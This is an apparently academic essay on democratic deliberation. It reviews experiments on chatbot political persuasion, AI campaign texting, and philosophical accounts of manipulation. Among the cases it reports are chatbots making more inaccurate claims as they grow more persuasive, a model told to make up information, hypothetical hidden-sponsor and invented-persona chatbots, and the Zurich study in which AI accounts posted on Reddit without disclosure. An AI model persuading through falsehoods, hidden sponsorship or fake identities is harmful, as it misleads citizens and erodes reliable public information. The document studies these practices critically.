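None of these authors gives exactly the following list. It is a synthesis, and they support some parts of it more directly than others.

1. Open discussion with a fair chance to be heard. Dahl asks for this under effective participation and control of the agenda, Habermas when he forbids leaving anyone out, and Meiklejohn when he forbids excluding any view.
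2. Reliable information. Meiklejohn's voters must hear the relevant facts, and Dahl's must be able to learn the consequences of each policy from more than one independent source. Cohen and Fung specify that the sources be reliable.
3. Freedom from persecution. Dahl requires that people can speak without danger of severe punishment and vote without fear of reprisal. Habermas rules out coercion of any kind.
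4. Citizens who form their own judgement. Here the main support comes from Habermas, who wants only reasons to move people, and from Rawls, who rejects terms that people accept because someone has manipulated them.
5. Real participants with roughly equal voice. Equality is central to Dahl, and Rawls's complaint about money belongs here too. That the participants should be real is an inference, since Dahl, Habermas and Meiklejohn could take it for granted. It follows most easily from Habermas's rule that people mean what they say, because an invented person can't mean anything.

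Influence need only be roughly equal, because exact equality is neither possible nor desirable. A resident who has studied the town's water supply for thirty years should have more influence on a debate about water than one who hasn't, as long as that is because her neighbours find her convincing.

### Why a legal right to speak is not enough

People can have a constitutional right to free speech and still be afraid to use it. The American First Amendment restrains the government, so a private employer who fires a worker over a political remark doesn't violate it. Mill wrote in 1859 that people might as well be in prison as shut out from earning a living, and that only those with a secure income could ignore their neighbours' disapproval. Violence is usually a crime, but a later trial does little for a speaker whose house has been burned down. Foreign residents can also face deportation for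 something that would bring a citizen no penalty. Abrams and three of the other leafleteers were deported in 1921. Dahl would extend political rights to every adult who lives permanently in a country under its laws, but residents who fear deportation can hardly exercise those rights.

Even a small risk can silence people, because the speaker bears all of it while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose a woman who earns $50,000 a year knows something that would save each of the 10,000 households in her town $20. She thinks there is one chance in fifty that speaking up will cost her a year's pay. Her expected loss is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, and her own household would gain only $20. The town would gain $200,000 if she spoke, but she has a good reason to keep quiet. Her neighbours won't notice that she held back, and may conclude from the lack of objections that nobody had any.

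Some people enjoy defying a threat. In March 1919 the mayor of Jamestown, New York, sent a committee to watch a Socialist lecture and censor it if necessary. One member was Robert Jackson, a young lawyer who later became a Supreme Court justice. USC reprints his report to the mayor. Jackson opposed socialism, but he found nothing illegal in the lecture, felt ridiculous, and asked the mayor to abolish such committees. He guessed that half of the audience's enjoyment came from knowing that someone was watching them. But Jackson could observe only the Socialists who came, not anyone who had stayed home for fear of the committee.

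Freedom from persecution means freedom from severe penalties, which frighten people without giving them any reason to change their minds. It can't mean freedom from every bad consequence. If a shopkeeper calls for the closure of the local school, parents may tell her that she is wrong and think less of her, and both are part of the discussion. Cases in between, such as dismissal from a job, can be hard to judge. A company that dismisses its own spokesman for contradicting it in public has a better excuse than one that dismisses a cleaner for the same remark.

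### What the sceptics leave standing

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that ordinary voters were incapable of the job theorists had assigned them. He complained, in a passage quoted in Essential Scholars' *Essential Joseph Schumpeter* (2022), that information was plentiful but seemed to make no difference. He wrote that the typical citizen "drops down to a lower level of mental performance" when turning to politics, and he found ignorance more shocking in educated people. He thought this happened because people take little care when they bear no immediate responsibility. The economics blogger DBx, in *Quotation of the Day* (2024), considers this an early version of the theory of rational ignorance, which holds that people don't study politics because one vote almost never changes the outcome.

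If Schumpeter is right, supplying reliable information is not enough to make voters well informed. Reliability still matters, because even a lazy voter does worse with false reports than with true ones. Schumpeter reduced democracy to a competition between leaders for votes, but he conceded that this competition normally requires considerable freedom of discussion and of the press. He also did not have much faith in elites as an alternative to the public. Piano (2018) finds that he disdained the abilities of elites at least as much as those of the public.

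The journalist Walter Lippmann had raised a related difficulty in *Public Opinion* (1922). Citizens act on pictures in their heads of a world too large for them to see, and other people supply most of those pictures. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who can't quite stay awake. He wanted experts to organise the facts for officials, and thought the public should do little more than support one side or the other when a dispute became serious. This weakens any version of independent judgement that requires people to study every issue. Dahl's version didn't require this, because he expected citizens to learn partly from experts and from people whose judgement they trust. Deciding whom to trust is therefore a large part of a citizen's judgement. Relying on others also makes reliable information more important, because people who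 can't check what they are told depend entirely on their sources.

*Democracy for Realists* (2016), by the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, argues that most people choose a party because of the social groups they belong to and then adopt its opinions, often believing that they reached them by reasoning. They cite the 1960 presidential election, in which Catholics voted heavily for John F. Kennedy, who was Catholic. If they are right, far fewer citizens form their own judgement than Habermas or Rawls would like. Some loyalty of this kind is sensible, since a union member may reasonably guess that her union has studied a labour law more closely than she could. But the condition that citizens form their own judgement is safer as a limit on what others may do to them than as a description of how they think. Someone who deceives a voter about what her party stands for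 still wrongs her, even if she follows the party without reflection.

Their account does not weaken the case for freedom from persecution, and it strengthens the case for real participants. If politics is a contest between groups, everyone needs to know how large each group is and what its members want. Surveys have found that the policy preferences of the American public as a whole have been fairly stable, even though many individuals know little about politics. This gives some support to a more hopeful view, although stable opinions can still be mistaken.

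The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to the goal of rational consensus. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that conflict is a permanent part of politics, that every consensus excludes somebody, and that calling it rational hides the exclusion. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Dahlgren (2005) finds deliberative democracy a useful idea, but one limited by its bias towards the rational. Schumpeter had already noticed part of the problem when he pointed out that people may all want health and still disagree about vaccination.

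Mouffe's argument is an objection to Habermas, who thinks a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it. It is a much weaker objection to Dahl, who expects people to disagree and then vote. Some deliberative theorists have also conceded part of Mouffe's point. Jane Mansbridge argues in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* that some conflicts of interest can't be described as a common good without distortion, and that discussion should then help people see where they differ. All five conditions can still be defended if nobody expects them to produce agreement. Adversaries also need to be heard and protected from violence, probably more than friends do.

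### A town debates a power station

Suppose a company wants to build a gas-fired power station beside the river in a town of 20,000 people, and the residents will vote on it. Supporters want the jobs and tax revenue, while opponents worry about noise, smoke and the river. If all five conditions hold, the residents will make their own decision, though it may still be a mistake.

Democratic discussion can fail when some views don't get a fair chance to be heard. For example, a planning committee might put two sites for a power station on the ballot but leave out the option of not building. Residents could study the sites carefully, argue well and choose the better one, but if most of them would have preferred no power station, the vote can't show it.

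Suppose instead that voters have that option but the information is unreliable. The only study of air pollution measured a similar plant running at half power, so its estimate is much too low. The local paper and both campaigns repeat the figure in good faith. More discussion won't help because everyone relies on the same study, just as extra voters don't help in Condorcet's theorem when they all follow one source.

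If the study is sound but people face persecution for speaking, the meeting might look much healthier than it is. An engineer at the company knows that the river is too low to cool the plant in dry summers, but she would lose her job for mentioning it. A labourer who fell ill at the company's last site has a residence permit that depends on his employer. Both stay away from the meeting, even though the law protects their right to speak as much as it did before.

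Independent judgement is harder to remove on its own, because most tricks also involve a falsehood. Suppose the power station's opponents learn which families have a child with asthma, and late at night send the parents distressing photographs of children in hospital. The photographs are genuine and the messages contain nothing false. The parents panic and vote against the power station without asking how much pollution it would add. A doctor who told them what the extra smoke would do to their children might frighten them just as badly, but they could check the claim and weigh it against the jobs.

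Finally, suppose that some of the participants aren't real. The council receives 60 letters from residents, 20 for the power station and 40 against. A lobbyist then sends 240 more in favour under invented names, which raises the share of letters in favour from 33% to 87%. An invented resident's argument about tax revenue may be good, and the council can assess it without knowing who wrote it. But a letter from someone who claims to have lived happily beside such a plant for ten years is worthless if that person doesn't exist. The count is worthless too, because it no longer measures how many residents support the power station.

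The council could protect itself by accepting letters only from people who publicly prove their identity. That would exclude the lobbyist's 240 letters, but also the anonymous letter the engineer was considering sending about the river.

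## How strongly can chatbots change political views and actions?

In experiments with paid participants, a conversation of under ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for one side moves people's views on a policy by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, more than a written message does. Opinions of famous candidates move much less. When campaigns offered voters such conversations in 2026, only a small share took part.

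Democratic discussion is partly for changing people's minds with arguments, so a chatbot doesn't threaten it just by being persuasive. But democratic discussion also depends on reliable information and on citizens having an equal voice. Chatbots that persuade with false claims could make information less reliable, and whoever controls a persuasive chatbot can argue with thousands of people at once, which could make citizens' voices less equal.

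### 707 issues and 19 models

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Much as in the imagined rent cap experiment, participants talked with a model that had been told to argue for one position. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

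Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking with it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points with a written message and by about 9 in conversation. The larger GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9 points with a message and 10.5 in conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained among people who had talked with GPT-4o, so a shift of nine points would have shrunk to three or four.

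Hackenburg and colleagues also changed one feature of the chatbots at a time to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to openly available models | 2.3 |
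| The same addition to models that companies had already post-trained | 0.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive when the researchers had post-trained them all in the same way, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computing power, their proxy for model size, would add only 3.2 points. Neither the researchers nor users could see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

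The researchers tried two kinds of post-training themselves. Training some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from earlier in the project made no measurable difference to persuasion. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change a person's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and the reward model selected which one to send. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, openly available model, from about six points to nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

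A small organisation could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models. It also would not be bound by any limits that a company such as OpenAI places on political uses of its products.

### More claims, more errors

The researchers gave the chatbots eight different sets of instructions. One told them to use storytelling, and another to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds. A third called for deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask voters about their experiences and listen without judging. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than telling the chatbots to be as persuasive as they could.

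Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions they tested. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes voters respond to evidence. Many psychologists had expected appeals to identity and values to work better.

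The claims were less accurate when there were more of them. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings the researchers compared with those of professionals. Instructions to use facts raised the number of checkable claims the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but lowered the share that was accurate from 78% to 62%. Adding the reward model also lowered accuracy, by 2.2 points, and the newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one.

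The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and post-training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, nearly seven of them inaccurate (about 30%), compared with 5.6 claims for the average version, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

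It would be natural to suppose that the false claims did the persuading, since a liar can invent a better statistic than any real one. But three results suggest that they were a by-product:

- When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points but it did not become more persuasive. Its effect was 0.7 points lower, which could easily be chance.
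- Once they took account of the total number of claims, chatbots that made more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive.
- Training models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

The most likely explanation is that asking a model for many claims makes it more persuasive and also makes it run out of well-supported ones. The test with made-up information is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction added so few errors. Still, if the false claims are a by-product, developers could in principle make these chatbots more accurate without making them less persuasive.

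*Science News* reported on this research in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, saying that AI is equally persuasive whether it tells the truth or lies. Participants apparently gave false claims about as much weight as true ones, and competition between ideas can't favour the truth if people don't notice which claims are false.

### Candidates in three countries

Most people have never thought hard about most political issues, but many have firm views on who should be president. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates.

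Afterwards, people who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked with the pro-Harris one. Because the two chatbots pushed people in opposite directions, each was responsible for only about half of the gap on average. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada, where the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

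Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a lot about Trump and Harris. An experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. About 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs with a chatbot, and few voters had seen years of campaigning on that subject. Compared with a control group, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the measure and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it.

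The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot raised Carney's share by 5.0 points, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised Poilievre's by 7.2. In Poland, the share choosing Trzaskowski in the first round was 9.5 points higher among people who talked with the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot than among those who talked with the pro-Nawrocki one. The equivalent difference for Nawrocki was 6.3 points.

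In the United States, the chatbots changed preferences mainly among people who opposed the candidate the chatbot promoted. Supporters' preferences had less room to change, but supporters became a little more likely to say they would vote, by 2.6 points for Trump supporters and 2.4 for Harris supporters. The Canadian chatbots had no reliable effect of this kind.

Here too, the chatbots were less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. The gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. It compares the effect with that of political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

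All the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but those arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study. The American gap was widest in the first message, where Lin and colleagues' estimates imply an average accuracy of about 88 out of 100 for the pro-Harris chatbot and 53 for the pro-Trump one. By the fourth message, the scores were about 92 and 83.

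Lin and colleagues used another AI model for this fact-checking. On news articles, its ratings correlated more strongly with the average rating of professional fact-checkers (0.79) than the professionals' ratings did with each other (0.62). But their published examples suggest that it also marked the chatbots down for being one-sided, which is normal in campaigning and isn't the same as being wrong. It gave a passage on Trump's education policy 20 out of 100, partly for leaving out criticisms of school choice, and gave a passage praising Harris's openness 0 because the praise was subjective. The gap between the parties may therefore partly reflect how much the chatbots praised their candidates, as well as how much they got wrong.

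Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more information about one side than the other. If so, a voter could get worse information about one candidate without anyone intending it.

### Does it help to know the voter?

Campaigns have long hoped to persuade people by microtargeting, which means tailoring messages to particular individuals or groups. The practice became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica was linked to the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election in 2016. According to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people have long doubted microtargeting because it can only work if different people respond differently to the same message. If an argument for a rent cap moves nurses and landlords equally, knowing which of them is reading doesn't help the campaign.

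Language models can write a separate message for each voter at almost no cost, which removed one practical obstacle to tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring: telling the model about the participant's existing opinion and reasons, training it on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and giving those details to the reward model. None of these added more than one point to the persuasive effect, and the average gain was 0.43. In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues also found that the chatbot was not significantly less persuasive when it did not personalise its arguments.

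In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University ran two studies on controversial American issues. Neither tailored messages nor interactive ones meant to make people think an issue through were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

The results on tailoring are easy to reconcile. If tailoring adds about half a point, most experiments will fail to detect it. With the spread of opinion changes assumed in the rent cap example, an experiment with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of 2.5 points. Researchers would need nearly 17,000 people in each group to reduce the margin to 0.43 points.

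The disagreement about dialogue is harder to explain, because Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of about three points or more. Their sample was much larger, which is a reason to give their result more weight. But dialogue that mainly encourages people to reflect may work differently from dialogue that supplies new claims at every turn.

A chatbot can also tailor its answers to what a person says during the conversation. Someone who says she is worried about her rent will get an answer about rent, even if the chatbot had no data about her beforehand. The small effect of personal data in these experiments is the added benefit of having such information in advance.

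### Newer models against campaign adverts

An earlier experiment found chatbots no more persuasive than campaign adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models and 19,145 participants. The two issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their residents.

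On immigration, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots increased opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the video. The researchers based that estimate on their earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the participants, because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page. All these figures are changes in the share of people who supported or opposed a policy, so they aren't directly comparable with average movements on a 100-point scale.

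The chatbots had more time to persuade people than a short advert does. In the typical conversation, the participant read 614 words from the chatbot and wrote 68 in reply, which takes several minutes. A campaign film might also persuade voters more than a short advert does if it could hold their attention for that long.

In a second experiment in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. Companies have since released more capable models, which may be more or less persuasive.

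Chen and colleagues did not find that instructing chatbots to use information made them more persuasive overall. The instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In the conversations, quoting sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion. Opinion moved most when the chatbot suggested that the participant do something, such as phone a representative. The researchers didn't assign these techniques at random, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already seems convinced. But the results cast doubt on the idea that a chatbot must make many claims to be persuasive. If it doesn't have to, the loss of accuracy may also be avoidable.

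### From opinions to actions

Persuasion experiments usually measure what people say they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could also get people to act. They recruited 14,779 British adults and asked models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to argue for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

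In the first of two experiments, people who had talked with the persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign and gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a small bonus. In the second, those who had talked with the chatbot were 19.7 points more likely to sign and 6.1 points more likely to direct a donation to the organisation instead of another charity.

The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was practically zero (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, which could also easily be chance. With so few combinations and strategies to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation.

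The comparison of strategies shows more clearly why effects on opinions and actions should be considered separately. Instructing the chatbot to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of any strategy. Getting people to plan exactly how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

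Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Political scientists distinguish persuasion from mobilisation, which means getting existing supporters to act. A campaign could therefore gain from chatbots even if they changed nobody's mind. Getting someone to a polling station is harder, though, than getting them to sign a petition. Signing takes only a few minutes, and the participants were already at a computer and being paid for their time.

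### How many people would take part?

All these experiments measure the effect on people who agreed to take part. Outside a survey, a voter can ignore the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck in their 2025 study and doubted whether people would sustain long political discussions with AI without being paid.

How much this matters is easiest to see with assumed numbers. Suppose a conversation changes 4 votes in 100, which is more than Lin and colleagues found in the United States but less than they found in Canada. Suppose also that it reaches 2% of voters and that a third of the effect lasts until election day. The candidate's share of the vote then rises by:

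0.04 × 0.02 × 1/3 = 0.00027, or about 0.03 percentage points.

In an electorate of five million, the chatbot would talk with 100,000 people and change 4,000 votes, of which about 1,300 would stay changed. That could decide only an extremely close election. If the same chatbot reached 40% of voters, the result would be:

0.04 × 0.40 × 1/3 = 0.0053, or about 0.5 percentage points.

That is nearly 27,000 votes. If they all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by more than a percentage point, enough to decide many close races.

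The real effect could be larger if the conversations happened just before the vote, because people would have less time to return to their earlier views. It could be smaller if the other side also had a chatbot, or if the people who chose to talk had already made up their minds. But none of these factors is likely to matter as much as the twentyfold difference in reach.

### Campaign texting in 2026

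American campaigns tried such conversations by text message before the November 2026 midterms. A person almost always wrote the first message, and an AI took over if the voter replied, according to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The companies selling the service give a language model material that the campaign has approved. One of them, Convos, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025. It hoped to work on more than 100 in 2026 and had about half that number by July.

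Convos also worked on the Wisconsin Supreme Court election that April. A group called Defend Our Courts used its virtual assistant to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and that over 10,000 of them, or about 1%, responded. If these conversations had changed 4 votes in 100 and none of the effect had faded, Taylor would have gained about 400 votes in a race she won by a wide margin.

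Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts, and that 10% to 20% of those people exchange ten or more messages. That would mean 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a conversation as long as the ones in the experiments. The company had sent two and a half million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The company reported these figures itself, and without a control group they can't show whether anyone changed their vote.

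Texting has weaknesses that a better language model won't fix. Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have begun to tune out political texts because they receive so many. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that ordinary campaign texts raise turnout only slightly. Knowing that the sender is an AI may put off some people, although the startup's representative said that others ask it more questions when they know. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell recipients when the sender is an AI.

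Republicans adopted AI faster than Democrats, and one Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were coming (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Some Democrats also used AI despite their reservations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI," but his team used chatbots to text voters (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). He described the decision as probably the most complicated of his campaign.

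Parsi wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them, and campaigns may gain more from these conversations by listening than by persuading. The chatbots record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use the answers to shape their later messages. Even if only 1% of a million people respond, a candidate can learn what 10,000 people are worried about, although people who answer political texts may differ from those who delete them.

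## When does AI persuasion become manipulation?

Most people would object if a campaign paid an actor to weep on doorsteps about an eviction that never happened, but not if a tenant who had really been evicted told the same story. Philosophers call the objectionable kind of influence "manipulation" and usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves people no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and each of the main accounts has trouble with some cases.

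### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, or "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power." A person can take an attempt to influence her into account only if she knows about it, in which case her decision remains her own.

Susser and colleagues imagine a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends openly parade fine martinis in front of him, he may give in, but they haven't manipulated him, because he knows what they are doing. Other friends, who know he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. They don't tell him why, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues argue that these friends have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he made the better choice.

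Guilt trips are a counterexample to the idea that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, although the target can hardly miss them. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who gives in to an obvious guilt trip either couldn't resist, which makes it coercion, or could have resisted but acted on a bad reason. Their reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

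### Bypassing reason

On another account, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) uses a political example to argue that manipulation can work through people's capacity to reason. A presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives is very sceptical about God but regularly quotes Scripture in his speeches. His listeners conclude that he is like them, and some vote for him because of it. Their conclusion is reasonable given what they have heard, and his plan depends on their drawing it.

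Widening the account of manipulation to cover every influence that doesn't work by giving reasons would make it far too broad, because it would then count wearing a suit to a job interview as manipulation.

### Faulty beliefs and emotions

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and people should focus on what matters most for their choice. He defined manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of these ideals. Lying is one way to do this. The campaigners who sent photographs of children in hospital to worried parents late at night did it without lying, by trying to cause more fear than the power station's smoke justified.

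Noggle judges an attempt to influence someone by the standards of the person making it, so a volunteer who spreads a false rumour she believes isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers ask whether the resulting belief or emotion is in fact faulty. Their test is easier to apply to a chatbot, because it doesn't require us to know whether a language model believes anything.

Nagging is a problem for this account too. A man who signs a petition because a volunteer has knocked on his door for the fourth time may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Noggle extended his theory in 2025 to cover such cases. He now holds that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement is a mistake. But the man may have made no mistake, because he may have sensibly judged that signing was worth it to avoid being disturbed again that evening.

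### Seeking agreement or seeking an effect

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas distinguishes speakers who seek agreement from those who act strategically. Speakers who seek agreement make claims that the listener is free to reject, and are willing to be corrected. Strategic speakers aim to produce a particular response in the listener. They can do this openly, as when two people haggle over a price. It becomes manipulation when the speaker deliberately lets the listener believe that they are both seeking agreement.

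A counterexample is a canvasser who works for an hourly wage and would promote the other side for the same money, but acts earnest to hide this. If everything she says is true and relevant, the voter still gets good reasons, and it seems too strong to say she manipulated him.

Similarly, a chatbot instructed to argue for one side may politely concede a point, but it will keep arguing for that side.

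### Four chatbots against the rent cap

Suppose the landlords' association in the nurse's city wants to use a chatbot to argue against the rent cap. It could do so in four ways.

**Open argument with true facts.** The chatbot tells the nurse that it works for the association, and it uses only true and relevant facts. Under all four accounts, this is not manipulation, even if she changes her mind. Gorin would add an exception, because he thinks even sound arguments can be manipulative. In his example, a man hopes to inherit money from a cousin who believes that life would be pointless without God. The man gives his cousin the best arguments against God's existence so that he will kill himself, and the cousin does. But the man's aim seems to be what is wrong there, since the same arguments would be unobjectionable in a philosophy class.

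**True facts that mislead.** Suppose another city capped rents, and the number of new homes fell from 1,000 to 700 the next year but rose to 1,100 two years later. The chatbot mentions only the 30% fall. The nurse concludes that caps stop construction, which is a reasonable inference from what she knows, so the chatbot hasn't bypassed her reason. But she now has a false picture, as the association intended, and doesn't know that the chatbot left anything out. Gorin describes a doctor who does something similar with a single fact. He wants a patient to refuse a treatment, so he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it instead of telling her that 90% do.

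The association could reply that every speaker has to leave things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with an example. On a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, a man on his way to a job interview deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Likewise, having to leave things out doesn't excuse omitting a fact to keep it from changing the listener's mind.

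The listener's expectations also matter. The nurse knows the landlords' leaflet gives one side, and she can look for the tenants' answer. She has less reason to look for another side when the argument comes from an assistant she also uses for recipes and tax questions.

**A hidden sponsor.** Suppose the association secretly pays the company behind that assistant to have it advise against the cap. The nurse starts out undecided and thinks it 50% likely that the cap would do more harm than good. She takes the chatbot for an independent adviser that gets such questions right four times in five. When it tells her that the cap would do more harm than good, her estimate should rise to:

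(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, or 80%.

But the association would have paid for the same advice whatever the truth, so the advice alone should have left her at 50%. By hiding the payment, the association raised her estimate by 30 percentage points without giving her any evidence. If the chatbot also gives arguments, she can judge them on their merits, but she would probably check them more carefully if she knew who was paying. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) similarly argue that persuasion depends partly on what people assume about a chatbot, including whose interests it serves.

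Hiding a speaker's identity isn't always manipulative. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the proposed American constitution under the name "Publius", which their readers could see was a pen name. The nurse, however, thinks she knows who is advising her, so she has no warning that her adviser's identity is hidden.

**An invented life story.** In the fourth version, the chatbot joins an online discussion as a tenant who lost her flat when a rent cap led her landlord to sell. Her testimony is as worthless as the lobbyist's letters from invented residents. The influence is hidden, the readers' belief is false, their sympathy is for someone who doesn't exist, and the chatbot is only pretending to seek agreement. This doesn't count as manipulation only on the account based on bypassing reason, because readers draw a sensible conclusion from the story, as the voters did when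 they heard the candidate quote Scripture. That account is a poor guide to chatbots in general, because they influence people largely by giving them reasons.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich used invented life stories in a real online community. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and ask others to challenge it. They award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their AI-powered accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025 without revealing that an AI had written the replies.

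The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. The first received only the post. The second also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another language model had inferred from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a delay, usually about 15 minutes, and a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

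The version that saw only the post earned deltas for 16.8% of its comments, the version with personal details for 18.0%, and the version trained on past successes for 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for human comments. The researchers reported that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments.

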